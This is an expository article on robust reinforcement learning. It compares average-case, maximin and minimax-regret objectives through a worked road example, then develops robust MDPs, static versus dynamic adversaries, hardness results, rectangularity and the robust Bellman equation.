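# Robust MDPs, worst-case objectives and minimax regret in reinforcement learning

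## Three ways to judge a policy that must work in many environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator, often in many variants of one, and judge it by its average performance across them. Robust reinforcement learning uses stricter objectives than the average. One is to maximise performance in the worst environment the agent might meet. Another is to minimise the largest gap between what the agent achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the environment in advance. Both objectives come from statistical decision theory, where they had taken shape by about 1950.

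### Environments, policies and contexts

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

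One run of a policy, called an episode, produces rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$. The return is their discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Transitions and policies can both be random, so the return can differ from run to run. A policy's expected return is its mean return over runs in one environment.

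An MDP describes a single environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual MDP to describe many. It adds a parameter $c$, the context, which determines the environment the agent faces. The context can affect the rewards, the transitions and the starting state, and it stays the same for a whole episode. A context distribution $p(c)$ gives how often each context occurs. In Procgen, a benchmark suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the context is the random seed that generates the level. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 seeds and test it on the full range. In medicine, the context is the patient, since two patients can react differently to the same treatment. For a self-driving car, it includes the weather, the time of day and the road surface.

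The standard training method for this setting is domain randomization. The designer picks the parameters that may vary and a distribution over them. The training program repeatedly draws contexts from that distribution, lets the agent act in them, and updates the policy to raise its return. The distribution does not change with what the agent has learned. Roboticists use the method because a simulator never matches reality exactly. As Kirk and colleagues explain, the hope is that a wide enough range of simulated contexts will come close to the real one.

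### Three objectives and the decision rules behind them

Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Each policy has one score per context, so the designer needs a way to compare lists of scores. It is nearly uncontroversial to reject a policy if another does at least as well in every context and better in some. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options. Three criteria have received most of the attention.

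The average-case objective weights each context by its probability:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi,c)\,]$$

Judging a policy by its average return requires the whole distribution $p$ over contexts. A designer with no basis for choosing one can treat every context as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason and usually credited to Laplace. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) matches this rule to domain randomization with a uniform distribution. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) points out that the rule's ranking of two options can change when one state of the world is counted as two duplicate states. Two engineers who divide the same roads into different numbers of contexts could therefore train towards different policies, even if they agree on all the facts.

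The worst-case objective, or maximin, drops the probabilities and looks only at each policy's lowest score over the set $C$ of possible contexts:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{c \in C} \; J(\pi,c)$$

This worst-case rule is the statistician Abraham Wald's. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) used losses instead of returns, so his version minimizes the maximum expected loss. He treated the problem as a game between two players with opposed interests, and thought the rule reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also found that, under fairly weak conditions, the worst-case solution is the best average-case solution for the distribution he called least favorable, which makes the best achievable average as bad as possible.

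Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, keeps the worst case but changes what it measures. A policy's regret in a context is the best expected return that any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own. The objective is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{c \in C} \; \Big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',c) - J(\pi,c) \Big]$$

Like maximin, minimax regret needs the set of contexts but no probabilities. It also requires knowing or estimating the best achievable return in every context, which can be as hard as solving each environment separately. Because regret subtracts one return from another, the rewards must lie on a scale where differences are meaningful, whereas maximin over a fixed list of scores needs only their order.

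If the loss is zero for the best decision in every state, as in Wald's treatment of hypothesis testing, minimizing the maximum loss is the same as minimizing the maximum regret. The two rules differ when the scores are raw returns, because the best achievable return then varies between environments. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies such criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Some critics object to minimax regret on axiomatic grounds, because removing an option that nobody would choose can change how it ranks the others.

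### A road in three conditions

Suppose a delivery vehicle must commit to one driving policy before anyone knows the road condition. The road is normal with probability 0.90, icy with probability 0.09 and blocked with probability 0.01. The numbers under each road condition are the expected returns of the three available policies.

| Policy | Normal (0.90) | Icy (0.09) | Blocked (0.01) | Expected return over contexts | Worst return | Largest regret |
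|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 0 | 91.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 0 | 78.3 | 0 | 20 |
| Cautious | 20 | 60 | 5 | 23.45 | 5 | 80 |
| Best available | 100 | 70 | 5 | | | |

No policy here does at least as well as another in every environment, so the uncontroversial principle doesn't rule any out. A different policy is best under each of the three objectives.

The fast policy has the highest average return, $0.90 \times 100 + 0.09 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 0 = 91.8$. The cautious policy is best under maximin because its worst return is 5, while the worst return of the other two is 0. Regret is the best return in a column minus the policy's return in that column. Fast driving has regrets of 0, 50 and 5, careful driving 20, 0 and 5, and cautious driving 80, 10 and 0. The careful policy is best under minimax regret because its largest regret is 20, compared with 50 for the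 fast policy and 80 for the cautious one.

The blocked road alone determines the maximin choice. Without that column, the worst returns become 20, 70 and 20, and maximin switches to careful driving, while the largest regrets stay the same. So a context that occurs once in a hundred trips, and in which no policy can earn more than 5, outweighs the other ninety-nine trips. In this example, Wald's least favorable distribution puts all its probability on the blocked road. If the normal and icy roads keep their ratio of ten to one, cautious driving has the best average only if the probability of a blocked road rises from 1% to above 93%.

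With equal weights of one third per context, the averages are 40 for fast, 50 for careful and about 28.3 for cautious driving. Careful driving therefore ranks first under insufficient reason, whereas fast driving ranks first under the actual frequencies. If the normal road is split into three contexts with identical returns, such as morning, afternoon and night, equal weights over the five contexts give fast driving an average of 64 and careful driving 62, which reverses their order. The split does not affect maximin or minimax regret, because repeating a column changes no minimum or maximum.

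The table covers only three policies, but a vehicle could also choose among them at random. Driving fast with probability 2/7 and carefully with probability 5/7 would cut its largest regret from 20 to about 14.3. Randomizing does not help under maximin, because any chance of driving fast or carefully lowers the return on a blocked road.

The three objectives favour different policies only because the vehicle doesn't have information about the road's condition. If it could observe the condition before choosing, it could drive fast on a normal road, carefully on ice and cautiously towards a blockage, for returns of 100, 70 and 5. That policy would be best under all three objectives, with the highest average, the highest minimum and zero regret.

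### When the average is the right target, and how it fails

If the designer knows the distribution of contexts that the agent will meet, and cares about total return over many episodes, the average-case objective is correct. Wald agreed that when a prior distribution exists and the experimenter knows it, the solution with the lowest average risk is optimal. At the frequencies in the table, the fast policy earns on average 13.5 more per trip than the careful one and 68.35 more than the cautious one. A firm that chose the cautious policy would give up that average of 68.35 per trip, and its gain on blocked roads would be worth $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$ per trip. Such a firm has no reason to use a worst-case objective unless a single outcome could ruin it, and in that case the returns in the table are probably wrong.

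This condition is hard to meet. Wald thought that experimenters usually do not know the prior, even where one exists. In reinforcement learning, the training distribution is often an artefact of the simulator or the designer's guess. Formal work therefore distinguishes the training distribution from the one used for evaluation. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, defines a separate distribution over contexts for each, with no guarantee that they match. Suppose the vehicle moves to a colder region, where the road is normal with probability 0.60, icy with 0.39 and blocked with 0.01. The fast policy now averages 67.8 and the careful one 75.3, so the policy that was best under the training frequencies is no longer best. In this example it is easy to calculate that careful driving is better once icy roads are more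 than 0.4 times as common as normal ones, but nobody can read off such a threshold in a simulator with dozens of parameters.

The average can also fail when the distribution includes the contexts that matter, because they may contribute too little to the average to influence the policy. A context with probability $p$ in which the policy has regret $r$ lowers the average by only $p \times r$. For the blocked road, that product is never more than 0.05, on a scale where good policies score above 90. Training algorithms usually stop near the optimum rather than exactly at it, and a shortfall of 0.05 is too small to detect in the noise of sampled returns.

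Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They then consider rare levels (their word for contexts) where a shortcut and the intended behaviour differ. If those levels make up a fraction $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ of training, then some policy that takes the shortcut on all of them is still approximately optimal. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

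Their experiments suggest that it often does. They trained agents by domain randomization in three small maze environments, varied the share of rare levels, and tested the agents on levels of the rare kind. In two environments the agents kept failing until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. These thresholds come from simple grid worlds and particular training budgets, so the exact figures should not be generalized far, but they are much higher than most people would expect for a capable learner.

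The result is striking because the policies in the theorem can observe which level they are in, so they do not have to compromise between levels as the vehicle must between roads. A policy that exactly maximized the average would act optimally on every level that has positive probability, however small, so the failure comes entirely from stopping slightly short of that maximum.

Poor performance on rare levels would do little harm if those levels were as rare in deployment as in training. It does harm when deployment makes them common, or when someone cares about one of them for its own sake. Dennis and colleagues describe domain randomization as training a policy that does well on average over the parameters, with no guarantee for any specific, difficult configuration.

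### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain environments

The entry of 20 for fast driving on ice is a mean. Suppose half of those trips go well and return 100, while the other half end in a skid and return −60. Even a driver who knows the road is icy and knows these odds cannot predict how a given trip will go. This is uncertainty about outcomes in a known environment. If the driver doesn't know whether the road is icy, there is also uncertainty about which environment it is. The same distinction appears in Wald's framework, where outcomes follow a probability law $F$ and the experimenter knows only that $F$ belongs to a given class.

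All three objectives average over outcomes within each context and differ only in how they treat the contexts. "Worst case" here therefore means the worst environment, scored by its mean return, and the −60 counts only through that mean. A road that always returned 20 would get the same score. Anyone who cares about the skid itself needs an objective that is risk-averse within an environment, such as conditional value at risk, which is the mean over a chosen fraction of the outcomes, taken from the worst end.

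The line between the two kinds is partly a modelling choice. A simulator's random seed determines every skid in advance, so one could treat each seed as a separate context, and a worst-case objective would then judge a policy by its unluckiest run. Kirk and colleagues instead leave the seed to chance, arguing that nobody controls such randomness in the real world.

The distinction also matters in practice, because evidence can reduce uncertainty about the environment but cannot make a chance event, such as a fair coin toss, predictable. A driver who feels the tyres slip in the first hundred metres learns about the road and can slow down. A policy can adapt in the same way if it can use its own history.

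A designer may know only part of the distribution over environments. For this case, Manski mentions hybrid criteria, under which a planner maximizes the lowest average consistent with the known part. The candidate environments can also be transition models instead of a short list of named conditions. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the policy must work under every transition model in an uncertainty set.

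## Robust MDPs: planning against a set of possible dynamics

In a robust MDP, the possible environments share their states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ usually contains all transition models within some distance of a nominal model, which is the single best estimate. With $J(\pi,T)$ as the expected return under model $T$, the objective is maximin over this set:

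$$\max_\pi \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi,T)$$

Each transition model plays the role of a context, but there are now usually infinitely many. If the designer knows only that a skid has a probability between 5% and 15%, every value in that range gives a separate model. The policy's expected return is at least the value of this formula if the true model is in the set, but it may be lower if the true model is outside it.

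The formula describes a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, knowing that policy, then picks the model. The policy may use the whole history of states and actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. In an ordinary MDP with known transitions, a single stationary policy that never randomizes is optimal from every starting state, so memory brings no advantage. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows with very small examples that all of these properties can fail in a robust MDP.

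### Origins

The idea goes back to Satia and Lave (1973). In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to both the max-min problem and an optimistic "max-max" problem, in which the transitions are as favourable as the set allows. They also considered a Bayesian version, and used the pessimistic and optimistic solutions as lower and upper bounds on its return. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the set by linear inequalities, which can express statistical confidence limits or verbal statements about what is likely. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the field's origins to interval Markov chains, a related model from formal verification, where researchers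 prove properties of systems mathematically.

The modern form dates from two 2005 papers. In *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) addressed the practical problem that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, estimates of which are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2005), whose technical report *Robust dynamic programming* dates from December 2002, attached a set of distributions to each state-action pair. He proved that the main results of dynamic programming, the standard way of solving MDPs, carry over if the sets have a property he called rectangularity. According to Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui arrived at similar formulations independently.

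### A policy that learns which model it faces

Grand-Clément's example of the value of memory has three states: a start, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. At the start the agent picks one of two actions. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state with probability $1-p$, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good and bad states both lead straight back to the start. The uncertainty set contains only two models, $p=0$ and $p=1$, so one action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad state, but the agent doesn't know which.

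An agent that knew $p$ would collect a reward of 1 at every second step, for a return of $\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 4.74.

A stationary policy picks action 1 with some fixed probability $x$. It earns a fraction $x$ of that return if $p=1$ and a fraction $1-x$ if $p=0$, so its guarantee depends on the smaller of the two. The best choice is $x = 1/2$:

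$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 2.37$$

A policy with memory can do much better. It tosses a coin for the first action, then repeats that action forever if it led to the good state, and switches forever if it led to the bad one. It has an even chance of missing the first reward and collects all the others:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 4.29$$

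No policy can guarantee more, because any first action succeeds half the time when averaged over the two models, and after that the agent can at best succeed every time. The guarantee is $\gamma/2 = 0.45$ below the informed agent's return because the first action is a blind guess. The coin toss also matters, though less than the memory. If the policy always began with action 1, the adversary would choose $p=0$, and the guarantee would fall to about 3.84. A deterministic stationary policy would guarantee nothing.

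The advantage of memory depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the designer expands the set from two models to every $p$ between 0 and 1. The adversary can now choose $p = 1/2$, which makes both actions equally good and leaves nothing to learn, so every policy earns 2.37. The added models cut the guarantee by almost half, even though they look milder than the original two, since neither action fails every time.

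A policy that depends on a long history is hard to compute, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Discounting limits how long the policy needs to use its memory. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the return, so a policy can come within 0.01 of the optimum by using its memory for 66 steps and acting arbitrarily afterwards. But 66 steps still allow far too many histories for a planner to list.

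### Static and dynamic adversaries

The adversary so far has been static, meaning it fixes one transition model before the run starts. A dynamic adversary may choose again at every visit to a state, as long as each choice comes from the uncertainty set. The same action in the same state can then have different transition probabilities from one visit to the next.

In the two-model example, memory doesn't help against a dynamic adversary, because the first transition shows what $p$ was but $p$ may be different next time. The best policy is to toss a coin at every visit, which gives a return of 2.37. This assumes the adversary must choose $p$ before the agent acts. If it could choose afterwards, it would always send the agent to the bad state.

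| What the adversary can do | Best guaranteed return ($\gamma = 0.9$) | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the agent knows $p$ | 4.74 | Always take the action that works |
| Fix $p$ at 0 or 1 for good | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then learn |
| Fix $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1 for good | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| Choose $p$ at every visit, before the action | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
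| Choose $p$ at every visit, after the action | 0 | Any |

A dynamic adversary can always imitate a static one by making the same choice every time. The agent's worst-case value against a dynamic adversary is therefore never higher than against a static one, and a designer who plans for the dynamic case gets a guarantee that also holds in the static case. Planning this way is more cautious and sometimes leads to a different policy. In an example from the lecture slides for PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, the agent must reach a goal in exactly two steps. Taking action b twice succeeds with probability 0.2. Taking action a twice succeeds only if a has one outcome the first time and its other outcome the second time, where the first outcome has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A dynamic adversary sets that probability to 0.4 and then to 0.6, so the agent succeeds with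 probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. A static adversary has to use one value $p$ for both steps, and $p(1-p)$ is never below 0.24 on that interval. Taking b twice is therefore better against a dynamic adversary, while taking a twice is better against a static one.

The appropriate adversary depends on how fast the uncertain quantity changes during a run. Tyre wear is practically constant during a trip, so a static adversary fits it, whereas gusts of wind vary within the trip and fit a dynamic one. The PRISM slides describe the dynamic assumption as often unrealistic, but it is usually easier to compute with.

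For discounted returns, the two adversaries often give the same value. Suppose the set is closed and the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in the others (a form of rectangularity). Against a fixed stationary policy, the adversary then faces its own MDP, where its actions are the transition probabilities. An MDP always has a stationary solution, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its choices over time.

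For the best guarantee over all policies, the two values agree only under a further condition, because a policy with memory may learn from a static adversary. Grand-Clément proves that they agree if the set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. They agree without convexity if the adversary's choices are independent across actions as well as states. The set with only $p=0$ and $p=1$ meets neither condition, which allows the gap between 4.29 and 2.37.

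If the set links the transition probabilities of different states, static and dynamic adversaries can give different values even when the agent has no decisions to make. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. One model sends both states to the first state, the other sends both to the second, and the set contains these two models and all their mixtures. A dynamic adversary alternates between the two models, so the system moves at every step and the return is 0. A static adversary must keep one mixture throughout, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it cannot reduce the return below about 4.99.

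### When the best action depends on where the run might have started

An uncertainty set that links the dynamics of different states also makes the optimal policy depend on the distribution over starting states. A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples has two starting states, A and B, and a discount factor of zero, so only the first reward counts. Both states share the same unknown $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In A, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average.

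An agent that is certain to start in B should play safe, because if it gambled, the adversary would choose $p=0$ and the agent would lose 1 on average. Now suppose the run starts in A or B with equal probability. If the agent always plays safe in B, the adversary chooses $p=1$ and the expected return is 0. If it always gambles in B, the adversary chooses $p=0$ and the expected return is also 0. Gambling half the time gives an expected return of 0.25 for every $p$, because changing $p$ raises the return from one state by as much as it lowers the return from the other.

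This is odd for an agent that can see its own state. Once it is in B, A is no longer relevant, yet its optimal policy there differs from that of an agent that was certain to start in B. This happens because the adversary picks $p$ before the starting state is drawn, and no single value of $p$ is worst for both starting states. In this example, no single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

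### Why the general problem is hard

Finding the best policy is computationally hard even for two models. Grand-Clément notes that maximizing the smaller of two expected returns, over policies with memory, is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Maximizing the average of the two returns is also NP-hard, so the worst-case objective is not the only source of difficulty. Ou and Bi credit the first hardness proofs for robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013).

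Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle in a network of one-way roads is a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic NP-hard problem.

In the proof, each town is a state and the agent has a single action, so there is no policy to choose. The run starts in a home town, which gives a reward of 1 at every visit, and the other towns give no reward. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along each road to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. It must also make the probabilities of entering each town add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it already do.

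This condition limits how long the adversary can keep the agent away from home, because it makes the agent spend equal time, in the long run, in all the towns it can reach from home. With $n$ towns, the average time between visits home is therefore at most $n$ steps. Variation around that average only helps the agent, since discounting means that arriving some number of steps early gains more than arriving the same number of steps late loses. The discounted return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this only if the agent comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time.

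A Hamiltonian cycle achieves this. Conversely, if the bound is achieved, the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, because any set of probabilities that meets the entry condition is a mixture of deterministic route plans, and each plan in the mixture would have to take the agent through all $n$ towns before returning home. With four towns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 2.91, while a round trip of three towns would give 3.69. A fast way to decide whether the worst-case return is as low as the bound would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone does not make the problem easy.

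It is strange that this should be harder than finding the best policy when the transitions are known, because the policy and the transition model enter the return in almost the same way. Both act through the probability of moving from one state to the next:

$$\Pr(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)$$

This expression is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, and so is the expected reward at each step. The two players differ in the sets they choose from. A policy can combine any behaviour in one state with any behaviour in another, so a planner can improve it one state at a time. In the network of towns, the adversary's choices constrain each other, because raising the probability of entering a town from one direction forces the adversary to lower the probability from another. Without the entry condition, it could treat every town separately, and finding the worst case would be as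 easy as solving an ordinary MDP.

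## Rectangularity: the assumption that makes robust planning tractable

Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, just as a policy's action in one state doesn't restrict its actions in others. The uncertainty set is therefore a product of smaller sets, one for each state or each state-action pair. Standard methods for solving MDPs then work with one extra minimization at every step.

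### Two kinds of rectangular set

Let $T_{sa}$ be the distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T_s$ be the list of these distributions for all the actions available in $s$. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if every state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ and the adversary may combine any choices from them. It is s-rectangular if every state has its own set $\mathcal{U}_s$ of lists and the adversary may combine any of those:

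$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{sa}\quad\text{(sa-rectangular)}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{U}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{U}_{s}\quad\text{(s-rectangular)}$$

The name comes from geometry. A rectangle in the plane consists of all points whose first coordinate lies in one interval and whose second lies in another, with no condition linking the two. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but some s-rectangular sets are not sa-rectangular.

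The coin-toss example from the previous section illustrates both kinds. Suppose action 1 leads from the start to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 does so with probability $q$. If $p$ and $q$ can independently take any value from 0 to 1, the set is sa-rectangular. If $q$ must equal $1-p$, as in the original example, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because the adversary cannot make both actions bad at once. The example with starting states A and B is neither, because the transitions out of both states depend on the same $p$.

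An uncertainty set can be defined by limiting how far the transition probabilities are from the nominal model. An sa-rectangular set of this kind gives each state-action pair its own error budget, while an s-rectangular set can give each state one budget that its actions share. A set with a single budget for the whole table of probabilities is neither, because an error in one state leaves less room for errors in the others.

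### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value $v(s)$ of a state is the highest expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the next states:

$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

The bracket is the payoff of landing in $s'$: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from there.

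To derive the robust version, start with a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ and an s-rectangular set. In the adversary's own MDP, an "action" in state $s$ is a list $T_s$ from $\mathcal{U}_s$, and the Bellman equation has a minimum because the adversary wants the return to be low:

$$v^\pi(s)=\min_{T_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

This step needs rectangularity. The adversary minimizes in each state separately, and the separate answers must fit together into one transition model that belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. The agent can also choose its action probabilities $\pi_s$ separately in each state, which leads to the robust Bellman equation:

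$$v^*(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\,\min_{T_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\,\big]$$

For an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can minimize each action's term on its own, and the equation becomes simpler:

$$v^*(s)=\max_a\,\min_{T_{sa}\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\,\big]$$

Grand-Clément proves that $v^*(s)$ is the best guarantee any policy can give from state $s$, with or without memory, if the set is closed and either sa-rectangular or both s-rectangular and convex. For a non-convex s-rectangular set, $v^*$ is the best guarantee only among stationary policies. In the coin-toss example with just two models, $v^*$ is 2.37 at the start, but a policy with memory can guarantee 4.29.

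The equation has exactly one solution. To see why, let $B$ be the operator that takes a list of values $v$ and computes the right-hand side for every state. Take two lists $v$ and $w$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them in any state. For fixed action probabilities and fixed transitions, the right-hand side is an average of payoffs. Replacing $w$ by $v$ changes each payoff by at most $\gamma d$, so it changes the average by at most $\gamma d$. Since this bound holds for every transition model, it holds for the minimum over models, and by the same reasoning for the maximum over action probabilities. Therefore:

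$$\max_s |Bv(s)-Bw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|$$

An operator that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. It has a single fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting list converges to that point. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 applications reduce the distance to $v^*$ at least a thousandfold. With $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 688 applications.

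The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity, so the operator has a unique fixed point for a closed set of any shape. However, that fixed point may not be the return that the agent can guarantee.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration applies the operator until the values settle. For an sa-rectangular set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with any values, such as zero for every state.
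2. For each state and action, compute the payoff $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ of every possible next state.
3. Find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ with the lowest average payoff. This is the inner minimization, and its result is the action's worst-case value.
4. Set the new value of each state to the highest worst-case value among its actions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values barely change, then choose in each state the action with the highest worst-case value.

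Under Grand-Clément's stopping rule, iteration can end once a sweep through the states changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. The values before that sweep were then within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$, and the policy based on them guarantees a return within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. With $\gamma=0.9$, a largest change of 0.001 puts the values within 0.01 of $v^*$ and the policy's guaranteed return within 0.18 of the best.

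A backup is the update of a single state. Suppose an action can lead to three next states with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The action's nominal value is $0.6\times10+0.3\times5+0.1\times0=7.5$. Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.4 of the nominal one, so the absolute changes in the three probabilities sum to at most 0.4. Probability moved from one state to another counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move at most 0.2.

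The adversary lowers the value most by moving probability from the best state to the worst, which reduces the value by 10 per unit of probability moved. It therefore changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the value falls to $0.4\times10+0.3\times5+0.3\times0=5.5$. If the agent also has a safe action that is certain to yield 6, it chooses the risky action under the nominal model but the safe one under the robust backup.

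At radius $\rho$, the risky action is worth $7.5-5\rho$, so the safe action is better once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3. The formula holds until $\rho=1.2$, when the adversary has removed all probability from the best state. After that, the adversary takes probability from the middle state, and at $\rho=1.8$ the worst state is certain. Choosing the radius is a statistical question about the data used to estimate the nominal model.

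The inner minimization for an L1 set therefore needs little more than sorting the next states by value. It has to run again in every sweep because the values change, and so does the order of the states. The adversary shifts probability towards whichever states currently have the lowest values, rather than towards a fixed list of bad events.

Robust policy iteration alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy in every state and improving the policy by maximizing against those values. Its error also shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. A round takes much more computation than a sweep of value iteration, because evaluating the policy requires solving the adversary's whole MDP. Partial policy iteration, which Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann proposed in 2021, reduces this computation by evaluating each policy only approximately.

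### When the best policy has to randomize

With an sa-rectangular set, the worst distribution for an action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes that action. Each action in a state therefore has a fixed worst-case value, and no mixture of actions is worth more than the best one. The same action remains best at every visit, because $v^*$ depends only on the state. So an sa-rectangular problem always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy, even if the set is not convex.

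When actions share a budget, the agent can do better by randomizing. Suppose the state in the worked example has two risky actions, each with the same payoffs and nominal probabilities as before, plus the safe action worth 6. If each risky action has its own budget of 0.4, each is worth 5.5, as is any mixture of the two, so the agent should choose the safe action. Now suppose the two risky actions share a single budget of 0.4. Always taking the first action still guarantees only 5.5, because the adversary uses the whole budget on it. If the agent tosses a coin between the two, however, the adversary can still move only 0.2 of probability in total, and the agent takes the affected action only half the time. The loss is $0.5\times0.2\times10=1$, so the coin toss guarantees 6.5, more than the safe action.

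Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied this wider class in 2013. A convex s-rectangular problem always has a stationary optimal policy, but sometimes every optimal policy has to randomize. Grand-Clément showed that if a state's transition probabilities depend linearly on $k$ unknown numbers, the agent never needs to randomize over more than $k+1$ actions there. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can only approximate them, though in practice this does no harm. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must take the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

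Randomized policies can also be hard to justify in practice. A doctor may not want to tell a patient that the treatment was chosen at random. This is a reason to prefer sa-rectangular sets, but they let the adversary make every action bad at once, which tends to produce more cautious policies.

### The game behind the equation

A zero-sum stochastic game resembles an MDP with two players. The rewards and the next state depend on both players' choices, and one player gains what the other loses. A robust MDP with a rectangular set corresponds to such a game in which the second player chooses the transition probabilities.

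Grand-Clément pairs sa-rectangular sets with perfect-information games, in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. The agent picks an action, and the adversary sees it before choosing from $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$. As in chess, neither side gains by randomizing. He pairs s-rectangular sets with concurrent games, in which the players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary may know the agent's probabilities but not the action the agent will draw.

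In the coin-toss example, letting $p$ and $q$ vary independently cuts the guarantee from 2.37 to 0, because the adversary sets both to zero. The return is also 0 against an adversary that chooses $p$ after seeing the action.

The game has a dynamic adversary and the robust MDP a static one, but the two give the same best guarantee for closed sets that are sa-rectangular, or convex and s-rectangular. For these sets it also doesn't matter who commits first:

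$$\max_\pi\min_{T\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,T)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{U}}\max_\pi J(\pi,T)$$

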